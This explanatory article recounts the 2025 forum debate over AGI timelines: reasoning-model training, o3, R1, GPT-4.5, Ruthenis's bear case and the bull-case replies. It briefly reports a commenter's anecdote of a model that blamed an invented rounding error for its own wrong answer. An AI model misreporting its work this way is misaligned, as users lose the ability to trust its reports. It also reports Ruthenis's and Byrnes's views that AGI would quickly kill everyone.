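# The early-2025 debate over AI timelines on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong

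## The models of December 2024 to March 2025 and why forecasts moved

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial general intelligence (AGI), or some similarly consequential AI, will arrive. AGI here means AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people do, including original research. Between December 2024 and March 2025, a series of new language models, beginning with OpenAI's o3 and ending with its GPT-4.5, set off an argument about timelines on two linked websites, the AI Alignment Forum and LessWrong. One side thought AGI was a few years away (the bull case), while the other thought current methods would stall before reaching it (the bear case). The best-known text for the bear case is Thane Ruthenis's *A Bear Case* (2025). The argument centered on a change in how developers train these models, which was only months old at the time.

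LessWrong is a public discussion site, founded in 2009 for people interested in reasoning well, and AI risk has long been one of its main subjects. The LessWrong team also built and runs the Alignment Forum, a smaller and more selective site for research on keeping powerful AI in line with human values. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (2018) explains that every post and comment on the Forum also appears on LessWrong, and that Forum members can promote LessWrong posts and comments to the Forum. The Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* puts its membership at 50 to 100 people; anyone else must go through a review queue or post on LessWrong and hope for promotion.

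Timelines were never the Alignment Forum's main topic. In a survey of 34 early users, general AGI forecasting scored 2.2 out of 5 for interest, while new theoretical work on alignment scored 4.4. This may be one reason so much of the 2025 debate, including the bear case, took place on LessWrong. Some of it is also on the Forum, where the page *All of Thane Ruthenis's Comments + Replies* shows Ruthenis arguing with other users about DeepSeek's computing budget and what mathematics benchmarks measure.

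### From predicting text to solving problems

In pretraining, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to raise the probability of the token that did come next. The usual penalty for a prediction is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the right token. The penalty is about 0.7 when *p* is 1/2 and 4.6 when *p* is 1/100. The average penalty falls over trillions of tokens. It falls in a regular way as developers add parameters, data and computation, though each further reduction takes several times as much of these as the last. The result is a base model, which predicts internet text. Until 2024, the main thing developers did next was to have people rate the model's answers and train it towards the answers they liked, which made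 it a usable assistant.

Reasoning models added another kind of training. A model does better on a hard problem if it first writes out intermediate steps, its chain of thought, and OpenAI's o1, which appeared in September 2024, had learned by reinforcement to write long and useful ones. The procedure is simple to describe:

1. The developer gives the model a problem whose answer is known.
2. The model makes several separate attempts, each a chain of thought followed by an answer. The attempts differ because the model draws each token at random, in accordance with its own probabilities.
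3. A program marks each answer, say 1 for right and 0 for wrong.
4. Training shifts the weights so that the successful attempts become more likely and the failures less so.

OpenAI did not publish its version of step 4, but the Chinese company DeepSeek published one in January 2025. For a group of attempts with marks *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on, DeepSeek gives attempt *i* the weight *A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean) / standard deviation, with both taken over the group. If the model gets a problem right in four of sixteen attempts, the mean mark is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has a weight of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training then makes every token in an attempt more or less likely according to that weight, within limits that stop the model from changing too much at once. A rare success counts for more than a common one. If all sixteen attempts fail, every mark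 equals the mean, so every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore needs a base model that already succeeds occasionally. It had done little for earlier, weaker models because their chains of reasoning went wrong before they reached an answer worth rewarding.

This way of learning is also inefficient. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice and publishes on AI, pointed out in a 2026 retrospective that a model may reason for hundreds of pages and then be told only whether its answer was right, with no indication of which step made the difference.

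Step 3 limits the method's direct use to checkable tasks, meaning those whose results a program can mark right or wrong, such as a sum with a known answer, a piece of code with tests, or a formal proof. Much intellectual work can't be checked this way. Climate scientists wait decades to learn whether a long-range prediction was any good, and meanwhile they disagree about which methods to use. Other work is only partly checkable. Tests can show that a program returns the right values on the cases tested, but not whether another engineer could maintain it.

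### o3 and R1

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 but did not release it yet. Its score on ARC-AGI, a set of coloured-grid puzzles by the AI researcher François Chollet, drew the most attention. The solver looks at a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Most people find this easy, but language models had struggled with it. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, scored about 5%. o3 scored 75.7% within the test's spending limit, and 87.5% when OpenAI let it use about 170 times as much computation. Chollet had been a prominent critic of the idea that language models reason, but he treated the result as a real advance. Some of the gain may have come from practice, since OpenAI had trained the tested version of o3 on three quarters of the public training puzzles.

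The other headline result was o3's score on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems assembled by the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI announced that o3 had solved 25% of them, up from about 2% for earlier models. It emerged in January that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems. Many readers therefore doubted the exact figure, though few of them doubted that o3 was far ahead of its predecessors. OpenAI also reported that o3 would rank among the best 200 or so human contestants in competitive programming, which, like the other benchmarks, consists of tasks whose answers can be checked.

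The model achieved such scores because it had become better at reasoning and had much more time to reason. According to 80,000 Hours, outsiders could not at first tell how much each contributed. The distinction mattered because a developer pays for training once but for thinking time on every question.

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, with freely downloadable weights and a report on how it had made the model. The report also describes a sister model, R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to its base model, V3, without first giving it worked examples of good reasoning. Fixed rules rewarded the model for correct final answers or code that passed its tests, and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American contest for strong high-school mathematicians, rose from 15.6%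 to 71.0%. It reached 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common answer among 64 attempts. The model's chains of thought also grew longer, and it began to recheck its work and drop failing approaches, though DeepSeek had not specifically rewarded either habit.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages, so DeepSeek trained R1 in more stages. It first trained the base model on a few thousand readable examples of long reasoning, then ran reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, as it had with R1-Zero, but with an added reward for keeping to one language. DeepSeek used the resulting model to generate many solutions and kept about 600,000 good ones. It then added some 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other ordinary work, and retrained the base model on the combined set. A last round of reinforcement learning combined rule-based rewards with scores from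 models that predict human preferences. R1 scored 79.8% on the same AIME, compared with 79.2% for o1.

A little over four months after o1 appeared, DeepSeek had matched it and published its own method, which used no exotic technique (DeepSeek had tried tree search and dropped it). The base model, V3, also took little compute to train. Vladimir Nesov, who often commented on computing budgets, told Ruthenis that V3 had needed about 5 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a quarter of his figure for the original GPT-4 of 2023.

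### Forecasts shorten

*The Game Board has been Flipped*, a LessWrong essay whose parallel version on the Effective Altruism Forum is dated 28 January 2025, urged people in AI safety to reconsider their plans, first because timelines had shortened. Nearly everyone the author knew of who had expected a long wait now leaned towards less than five years. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra's median for automating 99% of fully remote jobs was six to eight years, at least five years sooner than her 2023 estimate. The heads of AI companies were bolder: Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that "we are now confident we know how to build AGI", Dario Amodei of Anthropic spoke of two or three years, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, usually more cautious, spoke of three to five.

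The essay's figures from public forecasting sites are better evidence of how much o3 and R1 moved forecasts than the views of company heads or an author's acquaintances. The company heads had investors to impress, the acquaintances are not a representative sample, and the essay itself allows for groupthink. The forecast it follows on Metaculus, where people submit and revise probabilities, stood near 2040 until early 2023, then dropped to about 2033. By January 2025 it was at about 2030, but it had not moved dramatically in the most recent months. (80,000 Hours gives July 2031 for the start of 2025.) The largest drop had thus come two years earlier, in the first months after ChatGPT's release. The winter's releases had their greatest effect on the confidence of people close to the field and on their idea of how AGI would be reached.

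*The Game Board has been Flipped* is most convincing on the route to AGI. Many people had expected progress to slow as developers ran short of good text for pretraining. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks generates its own data. The model attempts problems, a program keeps the correct solutions, and the next model trains on them and can attempt harder problems. The essay concludes that the way to superhuman performance is clear in any domain with definite correct answers, and that AGI seems to require no brilliant insight. There was evidently also room to scale up, since outside estimates put the cost of computation for R1's reinforcement learning at around a million dollars, and the largest American companies could afford a thousand times that. The essay is more cautious about the limits that later mattered most. It is less certain that the method will extend to work without clear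 answers, such as good writing, and it says that nobody had solved long tasks.

One commenter thought the author had drawn the wrong lesson from DeepSeek. If a competitor can copy a costly model and give the copy away, the commenter argued, investors will stop paying for costly models, and AGI will come later. Others answered that cheaper AI would find so many more uses that total spending would rise. The first commenter replied that prices had already fallen tenfold and hardly anyone had noticed, because the models were too unreliable for customers. Another reader said the author was in an echo chamber, where people had no very good reasons for expecting AGI so soon. The objection about reliability was harder to dismiss than the one about investment, which had the least to support it at the time, since the same essay lists plans by OpenAI and its partners to spend $100 billion on data centres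 in 2025 alone, though they did not yet have all the money.

### February 2025 and GPT-4.5

On 2 February OpenAI introduced Deep Research, an agent built on a version of o3 that searches the web for several minutes and then writes a report with references. It correctly answered 26.6% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of about 3,000 expert-level questions, compared with about 9% for o1. The comparison favours Deep Research because it could look things up and o1 could not. The product mattered more to the timelines argument than the score did, because people pay for research reports and a program can't simply mark them right or wrong. The sceptical commenter under *The Game Board has been Flipped* granted that Deep Research would save some people a lot of time, but predicted that it would not do the actual research of a graduate student or a lawyer, and promised to come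 back in a year to check.

xAI, Elon Musk's company, presented Grok 3 on 17 February, and said that it had used ten times the computation of earlier leading models. A reasoning version scored 93.3% on the 2025 AIME, again by taking the commonest of 64 answers. The contest was only days old, which ought to have ruled out memorised solutions, but Ruthenis passed on a warning that it might not have done: small models had scored surprisingly well on it, and near copies of some of the problems turned out to have been on the web already. Anthropic followed on 24 February with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a single model that could answer at once or reason at length first, and with Claude Code, a tool that let it work on a programmer's files. Anthropic said it had put less effort into contest problems and more into the work customers bring. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks a model to repair real faults in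 open-source software and runs tests on the repair, the new model scored 62.3%, up from 49% for its predecessor. Both releases were solid improvements of a kind people had by then come to expect.

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February. It had more pretraining than GPT-4, commonly estimated at about ten times the computation, but no training in long chains of thought. Altman warned users that it would not crush benchmarks. It scored 36.7% on the 2024 AIME, against 9.3% for GPT-4o, and 71.4% on a test of graduate-level science questions, against 53.6%. Those were large gains, but the same OpenAI table showed scores of 87.3% and 79.7% for o3-mini, a small reasoning model that had come out four weeks earlier and cost a tiny fraction as much to use. Users praised GPT-4.5 mostly for its prose and tact, and many questioned whether it was worth thirty times GPT-4o's price per input token.

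GPT-4.5 weakened the simplest argument for short timelines, which for years had been that bigger models are smarter. It was much bigger than its predecessor, but many people struggled to tell the two apart. It was also close to a base model, and the reinforcement learning that had turned V3 into R1 might improve it as much or more. But if pretraining now added so little, the case for short timelines rested almost entirely on reinforcement learning, which had so far succeeded mostly in mathematics, code and other work that a program can check. Sceptics would then need to argue only that its gains would stay confined to those areas.

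Ruthenis, who thought GPT-4.5 looked like a "semi-flop", asked LessWrong's readers on 4 March how much language models were really adding to programmers' productivity, and posted *A Bear Case* on 5 March. The post is second in LessWrong's ranking for that month, with 377 points and 163 comments.

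## The case that language models would stall short of AGI

Ruthenis works on agent foundations, the theory of how goal-directed minds reason, and had argued as early as December 2023 that existing AIs reveal almost nothing about how to align AGI. In 2022, after seeing GPT-3.5, he could not imagine any further progress that wouldn't lead straight to superintelligence. He dreaded GPT-4, but when it came out he found it only somewhat better at physics puzzles. *A Bear Case* is his explanation of why superintelligence had not followed and why more of the same training would not produce it.

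### Why more training would not be enough

Ruthenis accepted that larger training runs would keep lowering perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next token, but argued that this no longer brought matching gains in general ability. He found GPT-4.5, for example, only subtly better than GPT-4, mainly at writing and tact. He expected GPT-5 to improve on GPT-4.5 by even less, and thought the pattern would hold for models with 1,000 and 10,000 times GPT-4's scale, which OpenAI might train by 2029.

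One reader replied that perplexity can't keep falling without general ability. People who pursue goals and notice their own mistakes leave traces of both habits in what they write, so a model that predicts their text well enough must reproduce those habits. Ruthenis agreed that a perfect predictor would have to do this. But he thought a model could lower its error more easily by memorising facts, and that developers would run out of data and computing power before training forced it to learn anything deeper. The reader answered that general rules are often easier to learn, since models learn a rough method of addition instead of memorising every sum. Neither side had measured which kind of learning would dominate in much larger models.

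Ruthenis thought that general ability had stopped growing and that new models still seemed cleverer because users were supplying much of the cleverness themselves. He called this eisegesis, which means reading one's own ideas into a text. If a model offers sixteen research ideas and the user picks the one worth pursuing, the choice adds only four bits of information (2⁴ = 16), but the list is useless without it. Ruthenis said that models left to themselves pick the obviously right idea no more often than chance. He applied this argument to a report that an AI had produced a new scientific hypothesis. The scientists had chosen a problem that they knew contained an easy discovery, which he counted as about 90% of the work, and had then picked the correct hypothesis from the several that the model generated. This is a fair criticism of many demonstrations, but his claim that models choose no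 better than chance is an impression from his own use of them.

Ruthenis is also unconvinced by the usual defence of the models' uneven abilities, that people are bad at some things too. He argues that a person who can do one task can nearly always do a very similar one, while a language model often can't. He therefore pictures a model's competence as scattered points in the space of possible problems, each with a small neighbourhood around it. The points are problems whose solutions are in the training data. His examples of the gaps between them are trick questions, such as 9.11 − 9.9, the number of r's in "strawberry", and the riddle of the wolf, the sheep and the cabbage that must cross a river. Another user compared these to optical illusions, and Ruthenis granted that quick human judgement has a similar weakness. A bigger problem with the picture is that outsiders don't know what the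 training data contain. Its supporters can explain any success by supposing that the data included something similar, which makes the picture more useful for explaining failures than for predicting them.

Ruthenis thought AGI most needed agency, meaning the ability to stay on target through a long chain of steps, even once the task has become far more complicated than anything the model has memorised. He thought models were still about as bad at this as GPT-3.5. Coding agents broke down when a program grew complex enough, and agents playing games such as Pokémon got stuck in loops and escaped only by accident. (A later model, Claude Opus 4.7, finished Pokémon Red in May 2026, according to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).) He dismissed apparent progress on the benchmark of METR, a group that measures what AI agents can do, because its tasks were cleaner than real ones. He also didn't think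 reinforcement learning would help much outside work that is easy to check. He had expected reasoning models to learn a compact procedure for reasoning to any length, as a person who learns long multiplication can multiply numbers of any size. Instead, each model seemed to have a fixed range, and OpenAI had to train o3 further to get beyond o1's. He expected agents to develop in the same way, with each extension taking far more resources than the last.

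Finally, Ruthenis argued that if language models had even the beginnings of general intelligence, a crude program built around them would have brought it out. In early 2023 programmers had built such a program, AutoGPT, which gave a language model a goal and ran it in a loop so that it could plan, act and look at the results. In his view, AutoGPT had not brought out any general intelligence, and two years of more elaborate programs had added almost nothing.

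A commenter offered long chains of thought as a counterexample. Nobody had obtained good ones from earlier models just by asking, but after o1 and R1 appeared, researchers found that they could get them from an ordinary model by training it on about a thousand worked examples. Ruthenis's reasoning would have led someone in early 2024 to conclude that models lacked the ability. Ruthenis replied that asking a model to think step by step had raised its scores almost at once, whereas no similar instruction had ever made a model pursue a goal better. The commenter did not accept that the short reasoning this request produced was an early form of long chains of thought. The example considerably weakens the argument from AutoGPT, because AutoGPT's failure showed that a prompt could not bring out agency but left open whether training could.

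### The forecast and what would overturn it

Ruthenis expected language models to be very useful tools throughout the economy by the 2030s, transforming or abolishing some narrow jobs. But he thought current methods would not produce AGI, agents of broad scope, or AIs that could work alone as outstanding engineers. AGI would come from a different approach, which might be a slight change to the present design or something completely new. He roughly guessed that this would take 5 to 15 years, until about 2030 to 2040, because he thought few new ideas were missing. He also thought that, by default, AGI would kill everyone within a year of its discovery.

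In the comments he put his confidence in this picture at about 80%, while several readers who broadly agreed gave it 60% or 70%. His other 20% covered the chance that someone would build a self-improving system out of the models' skill at short mathematical and coding problems, or that the next simple training trick would happen to bring out agency. He did not expect longer chains of thought to solve mathematics, but said that if they did, he could not estimate the consequences and his other predictions might no longer hold.

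A reader asked Ruthenis for the easiest problems that he was 95% sure AI would not solve by the end of 2025, and he named three. Models would not regularly suggest useful and non-obvious directions for his own research, or competently play games like Pokémon without having trained on them. Nor would more pretraining and practice on checkable tasks alone stop them from falling for trick questions as a class. He then lowered the figure to 76%, because he was 95% sure only if the bear case was right, and he gave that an 80% chance (0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76). The 76% is a minimum, because AI might have failed at these things even if the bear case was wrong.

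Someone else wanted to know what would change his mind. He listed six observations:

- Language models become useful for generating hypotheses in his agent-foundations research.
- Competent people start taking direction from models on such things as business ideas and research, where until then they had given it.
- o4, the expected successor to o3, plays games like Pokémon without training for them.
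- A model does well on the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematical problems that carry a prize of a million dollars each.
- Agents build a very large program that solves a new problem without human help, or all competent programmers leave the writing of code to AI.
- The skills of reasoning models begin to spread in ways that are hard to measure and that look frightening to him.

He later added that if he was wrong, it would probably take an argument or a subtle observation he had not yet thought of to persuade him.

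### Other sceptics

A commenter who was very probably Steven Byrnes, a researcher on the safety of brain-like AI, agreed with the conclusion but for a different reason. Anyone who builds a company or a large program gains a lot of interlocking knowledge about it, such as who does what, which parts depend on which, and what the odd constraints are. None of this is on the internet, so a model can't learn it in pretraining and has to get it all from its context window, the text it can consider at one time. People are worse than models at absorbing such material in the first few minutes, but they keep learning it for months.

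The commenter offered a way to tell which long tasks are affected. If a capable stranger could take over halfway through after a brief look at the notes, a future model can probably do the task, however long it is. Ruthenis thought this restated his own point about agency, and doubted that many real tasks are so easy to hand over. But if a model succeeded at a long task that was easy to hand over, that would count heavily against Ruthenis's version and hardly at all against the commenter's. Another participant suspected that tasks of this kind were already enough to speed up AI research significantly. In June 2026 Byrnes stood by his general scepticism but regretted using the word "plateau", pointing out that chess engines get stronger with every version but will never take over the world.

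The picture of competence as scattered points came from Cole Wyeth, a doctoral student in computer science. In *My model of what is going on with LLMs*, posted three weeks before *A Bear Case*, Wyeth (2025) traced the models' weakness to the way they learn. He argued that because training asks a model to predict one token at a time, the model has almost no way to deliberate across many. A reader pointed out that a model forms an internal representation at each position in a text, that later positions can consult it, and that training favours representations that help with tokens far ahead. Wyeth conceded that this removed a fairly important support from his argument. A second reader restored part of that support by pointing out that information climbs at least one layer of the network whenever it passes from one position to a later one, so no chain of internal steps can be longer than the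 number of layers, however long the text. A model can think for longer only by writing down its intermediate results, as it does in a chain of thought, but Wyeth doubted that anyone knew how to train a model to write down the useful ones.

Wyeth also thought it telling that models knew far more than any human and had still discovered nothing important. A reader objected that almost no humans had either. Wyeth replied that the models' failure was surprising because they knew so much, and that they could not manage even a project that would take a mediocre employee a week or a month. He said that a sound and reasonably novel physics or mathematics paper, with a model as its main contributor, would completely change his mind. By mid-2025 he put the chance of AGI within a few years below 50%, but high enough that he prioritized safety research over his academic career. That autumn he still found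 that reports of important proofs by AI were overstated, for example because an expert had steered the model or because the result was not new. AI proofs from 2026 have since made that finding out of date.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, gave two forecasts, depending on whether models like o1 and o3, perhaps built on the next generation of base model, could improve themselves without human help and outside narrow areas. If they could, he expected that to happen in two or three years. If they couldn't, he thought AI still needed one advance on the scale of the transformer, the 2017 design behind modern language models, and about ten years seemed reasonable. His median guess was that they couldn't, though he was not very confident. In that case he also expected a slump in AI within about a year. No slump came, and in March 2026 the head of the chipmaker Nvidia spoke of a trillion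 dollars in orders through 2027. Ruthenis had been more careful and refused to predict that the boom would end in any particular year.

### Objections to the argument

Some readers thought that Ruthenis had made his view too hard to refute. One said that a model which met the six conditions would practically be AGI already, so Ruthenis was promising to change his mind only when it no longer mattered. Ruthenis called the complaint valid. He had written the list to show that his view could be proved wrong, not to give early warning signs. Another reader defended him by noting that people had believed chess and Turing's conversation test required general intelligence, yet machines managed both without it. This reader argued that anyone who sets an easier test risks the same mistake, but admitted that relying on harder tests may mean AGI gives no clear warning until the last moment.

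Suggestions for intermediate tests included having models play new games against average people, take on paid work through freelance sites, or enrol in an online university and try to graduate. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, said he would very much like to measure the first two, but that the third would be much harder because a degree takes years.

*A Bear Case* also tries to explain why other people disagree. Ruthenis writes that some of them desperately want language models to matter more than they do. He thinks people worried about AI risk want the opposite, but try so hard not to fool themselves that they overcorrect and believe the hype. The first reply was that many more people desperately want the models to matter less. Another commenter suspected that wishful thinking favours long timelines on the whole, because long timelines let researchers keep working on the projects they like.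 Ruthenis agreed that the argument works about equally well in both directions, and admitted in a footnote to nagging doubts that he was fooling himself. He settled the question by his own experience with the models, which had left him "thoroughly underwhelmed". That experience is evidence, but much of it comes from one person's work in a small theoretical field, where models had relatively little to learn from.

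Several sceptics who accepted most of the post objected to its ending, in which the missing idea arrives and everyone is dead within a year. Ruthenis had argued in the comments that major advances tend to come from outside the leading line of technology; cars, for example, did not come from improving horses. Kwa agreed but disputed how fast such advances take over, since the cars of 1910 were only a little better than horses. He calculated that if AI makes little progress for eight years and a new idea then brings about a takeover within one, the rate of progress has to jump about eightfold. By his reading of the data, the move to transformers had less than doubled it. Ruthenis replied that he was not interested in arguing about speed.

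In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) provides the argument that Ruthenis left out. He argues that the human cortex runs one fairly simple learning algorithm that nobody has yet worked out, and that it is general enough to have produced farming, science and rockets without redesign. Someone who found a similar algorithm might need at most 30 person-years of work to get from an unimpressive prototype to superintelligence, and perhaps just one gaming graphics card to train it. Byrnes guessed that this was 5 to 25 years away, and conceded that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with so much profit at stake. His reasoning depends on disputed claims about the brain. It is also independent of the bear case, since someone can expect language models to stall and still think that their replacement will take many years to mature.

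### GPT-5, jobs and a later exchange

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 to a mixed reception, and some users found it flat. The release is not a clean test of Ruthenis's prediction, although it looked like a success for him. In February, in a comment under Wyeth's post, he had said that the product called GPT-5 would combine OpenAI's existing kinds of model. His prediction was about a language model at least a hundred times as big as GPT-4, and he expected that model in 2026. The largest models in his forecast are further off. One commenter on *A Bear Case* calculated that a training run with 10,000 times GPT-4's computation would need about three million chips of a generation that did not yet exist, 12 gigawatts of power and a $300 billion training system, and would probably not be possible until 2030.

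OpenAI's later version numbers don't indicate scale either. Models improved quickly through 2026, but developers were also expanding reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from the improvement what pretraining alone would have achieved. The narrow claim about prediction error is therefore still open. The post also gave the general impression that people should expect little from any new model, and the improvement is evidence against that.

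Ruthenis's predictions about jobs are even harder to score, because he gave few dates. He thought AI companies' publicity might at some point encourage mass layoffs, and that the firms that made them would fail and lose their business to firms that had not. This had not happened by December 2026, but he never said it would by then. One reader feared a worse version, in which public services mistakenly dismiss their staff and never hire them back, because their users can't go elsewhere. Ruthenis also expected AI to replace surprisingly few workers outright and to be used mostly as a tool, for example by a senior programmer who runs several models in place of a team of juniors. He noted that this would reduce demand for junior programmers just as surely as a model that could do a junior's whole job. Junior hiring figures therefore can't show whether AI is being used as a tool or replacing workers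 outright, and a better test is whether a senior programmer is still needed to run the models.

Ruthenis returned to the subject in mid-2025, after Anthropic released Claude 4. A researcher in the thread had tried every few months since 2022 to use language models for mathematical work, and reported that the models had become useful. Getting back into an old project used to take days, but was much faster now that Claude 3.7 could answer questions about the notes. Claude 4 could continue the notes with definitions, assumptions and a theorem, and often got a step or two past what the researcher had already worked out before making a mistake. The researcher said that a more pleasant personality could not explain this, and that there were too many correct formulas for the researcher to be just reading meaning into the output.

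Ruthenis found the report useful, but it did not change his view. He said he had expected models to get better at grasping existing material precisely, though he admitted he had not written this down beforehand. He would worry if models rapidly improved at producing new ideas unaided, but in this case the researcher had already done most of the work in the notes. The researcher replied that progress felt very rapid to anyone working near the limit of what models could do. Ruthenis conceded that he might have misjudged how the difficulty of ideas scales, in which case models could be superhumanly good at producing them by 2030.

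## The case for AGI within a few years

Few of the readers who argued for short timelines in the comments on *A Bear Case* thought the models of March 2025 were close to AGI. They agreed that the models were unreliable and bad at long tasks, but expected fairly ordinary work to fix this. One commenter saw no reason AI needed a major new idea. Better training data, reinforcement learning on many kinds of tasks and a few efficiency gains might be enough. If they weren't, AIs built to assist AI researchers would probably help find the missing ideas sooner. The commenter was still not confident of very short timelines, because the work might take a while and the money might run out first.

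### Larger models and new kinds of training

A commenter, very probably the alignment researcher Abram Demski, argued that a model 10 to 10,000 times larger than GPT-4.5 might generalise as well as a person. GPT-4.5 was still a small fraction of the size of a human brain, as far as the two can be compared, and the commenter likened it to a long-lived parrot that had heard the whole internet, which nobody would expect to generalise as well as a person. If greater size wasn't enough, reinforcement learning offered another route. A model that can write out unlimited intermediate steps can in principle carry out almost any computation, so training its chains of thought is a search through possible programs that starts from patterns of human reasoning. The search could find very general programs, but nobody knew how much computation that would take.

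Other readers checked the comparison with the brain. One guessed that GPT-4.5 had ten trillion parameters, against perhaps 100 trillion connections in a brain. Another put the brain's connections at 200 to 300 trillion and calculated that a model with 250 trillion parameters would have to train on about 2,700 trillion tokens, far more text than exists, even if it used only a thirty-second of its parameters at a time. That model would be only 25 times the guessed size of GPT-4.5, so the upper end of Demski's range was far out of reach. The argument supports expecting more from larger models, but not any particular date for AGI.

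In a 2026 post, Ruthenis accepted that larger models are better at nearly everything, including skills that are hard to measure, but he doubted that developers could enlarge them much further or much faster. He had conceded less in 2025, when he expected even enormous models to bring only subtle improvements.

Demski also argued that AI companies change methods when the old ones stall, as OpenAI had done with o1. He developed this argument in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate with Tsvi from July 2025. Demski put the chance of self-improving AGI by about 2030 at 50% to 60%. Tsvi thought the kind of work AI companies were doing had less than a 4% chance of producing it by then.

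Demski first argued by extrapolation. GPT-2 wrote like a middle-school pupil, GPT-3 like a high-school pupil and GPT-4 like an undergraduate, so it would be odd if progress stopped at about the human level. Tsvi replied that it wouldn't be odd, because the models learn from what people have written. Demski agreed that this defeated the argument as stated, and argued instead from the limits of each training method. Pretraining can at best match what people write in large quantities. Training on human ratings can at best reach what people can recognise as good. Training on checkable tasks can reach anything a program can test, which may be far beyond human ability. Developers had thus raised the limit twice in under three years, and Demski expected them to do it again.

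Tsvi thought a strong mind needs many algorithmic ideas, which evolution found through a very long search and which people mostly don't have yet. He argued that when a model does something impressive, we should conclude partly that the task needed less intelligence than we had supposed. He also thought written text is a poor guide to discovery, because it leaves out the false starts and small corrections that led to the result. Demski replied with an experiment in which models were given only the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function and could sometimes write the function down. Tsvi thought this showed only that the models had attached a name to a concept they already had, whereas a child works out for itself what a chair is before learning the word.

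A listener at an earlier live debate between the two had noticed that Tsvi would name a shortcoming and Demski would suggest a remedy, with no reason to think the list of shortcomings was complete. Demski answered that researchers who want more capable AI can fail as often as they like and try again. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the remaining problems are insoluble, but it doesn't show that five years is long enough to solve them. Demski also admitted that his timelines depended heavily on whom he had talked to last. His median was decades away after talking with Tsvi and less than ten years away after talking with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, so his 50% to 60% estimate is a weak guide for anyone else.

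### Memory and small improvements

Another commenter, probably Seth Herd, agreed with almost everything Ruthenis had written about language models but still expected human-level AI soon. The commenter argued that language models are like a human genius who cannot form new memories or stick to a task, and who would therefore be nearly useless. They resemble the rear part of the human cortex without the regions that handle planning, rapid memory and choosing between actions, but developers could supply substitutes with known techniques. A search system can look up stored notes, further training can make important lessons permanent, and reinforcement learning already teaches models to organise their thinking where answers can be checked. The commenter guessed that such an agent would cost $20 to $30 a day to run and would then improve gradually over years.

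One reader asked how anyone would train the combined system, since there aren't billions of examples of such a system pursuing goals. The reader also described a model that got the right answer by running a program, then repeated its own wrong answer and blamed an invented rounding error. Extra parts don't help if the model at the centre doesn't use their output. Another reader thought the missing parts might take two years or two decades to build, and saw the fact that nobody had built them yet as some evidence that they were hard. Ruthenis's own answer, already in his post, was that AutoGPT and its successors had failed.

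Ruthenis and Thomas Kwa of METR argued at length about whether small improvements could add up to AGI. Ruthenis thought that evolution can get almost anywhere in small steps, because every intermediate organism works, but that inventors can't. His example was the airplane, which nobody arrived at by improving carriages. Kwa replied that steady progress requires only many separate sources of improvement. He cited the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Contestants had cut the time fifteenfold with 21 innovations, or about 14% per innovation, compounded. Large developers can also improve their data and chips.

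When someone offered the transformer as a counterexample, Kwa and another reader replied that it combined several earlier inventions. Kwa added that the graph of prediction error over time showed no visible break when it arrived. Ruthenis withdrew his claim that technology has no continuous path from one design to another, though he still expected AGI to come from outside the leading line of research. He suggested that the record looks smooth because a new approach starts out worse than the old one and companies adopt it once it is slightly better. The speedrun is good evidence that small steps can greatly reduce the compute needed to reach a known result, but weaker evidence that they can produce a new ability.

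### Why 2030 matters

Vladimir Nesov argued that AI had progressed rapidly partly because spending grew much faster than chips improved. Unless AI transformed the economy first, he expected this growth in spending to end around 2030, since at the same rate a training system in 2034 would cost about $15 trillion. Computation would then grow only as fast as chips improved. If more computation makes AGI more likely, AGI is therefore more likely to arrive in any given year before 2030 than in any given year after it. Demski used this argument in his debate with Tsvi to explain why his yearly probability of AGI fell sharply after 2030.

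Nesov's argument is more about when AGI would arrive than about how likely it is overall. Someone who gives AGI a 5% chance in total can accept the argument and put most of that 5% before 2030. The argument also implies that if AGI hasn't arrived by then, the wait could be long. Ruthenis came closest to answering it in a reply to another reader, who had stressed how much money and labour was going into AI. He said he had already allowed for that, and would otherwise have found "no AGI by 2040" more plausible.

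### Long-horizon agency

Kokotajlo asked Ruthenis whether AI would "solve software engineering" in the next few years, meaning that a scientist at a leading AI company could run a team of AIs in place of a team of really good engineers. Kokotajlo thought this would probably happen. His 50% mark was in 2028, with perhaps 30% of his probability spread across the 2030s. Ruthenis expected AI to automate parts of the work, such as building simple apps, but to fail at the whole because it could not stay on course. They soon agreed on where they disagreed. Both thought AI most needed agency over long tasks, which Kokotajlo called long-horizon agency, but he thought models had been gaining it for years, while Ruthenis thought they had barely begun.

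Kokotajlo expected developers to double both the number of training problems and their average length about every six months, so that models would work up from short tasks to long ones. Ruthenis predicted that this would "somehow not work" beyond a certain length, and that the computation required would rise steeply, perhaps exponentially, as tasks approached that length. Another reader doubted that agency would be enough, because it may stand out only as the current bottleneck, and models that acquired it would then face others.

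The disagreement was unusually easy to test. In an exchange with Kokotajlo that spring, a sceptic who was very probably Cole Wyeth predicted that the length of software tasks AI could complete would not grow sixteenfold in two years, and that AI's performance on real work would fall further behind its benchmark results. Kokotajlo agreed that his timelines would lengthen significantly if the growth faltered. The sceptic later said he would change his mind if AI passed 8 to 16 hours on realistic software tasks, and offered to bet on it. Someone else proposed a harder test, in which an AI often completes messy software jobs that take a skilled person a week and checks with the client to settle ambiguities.

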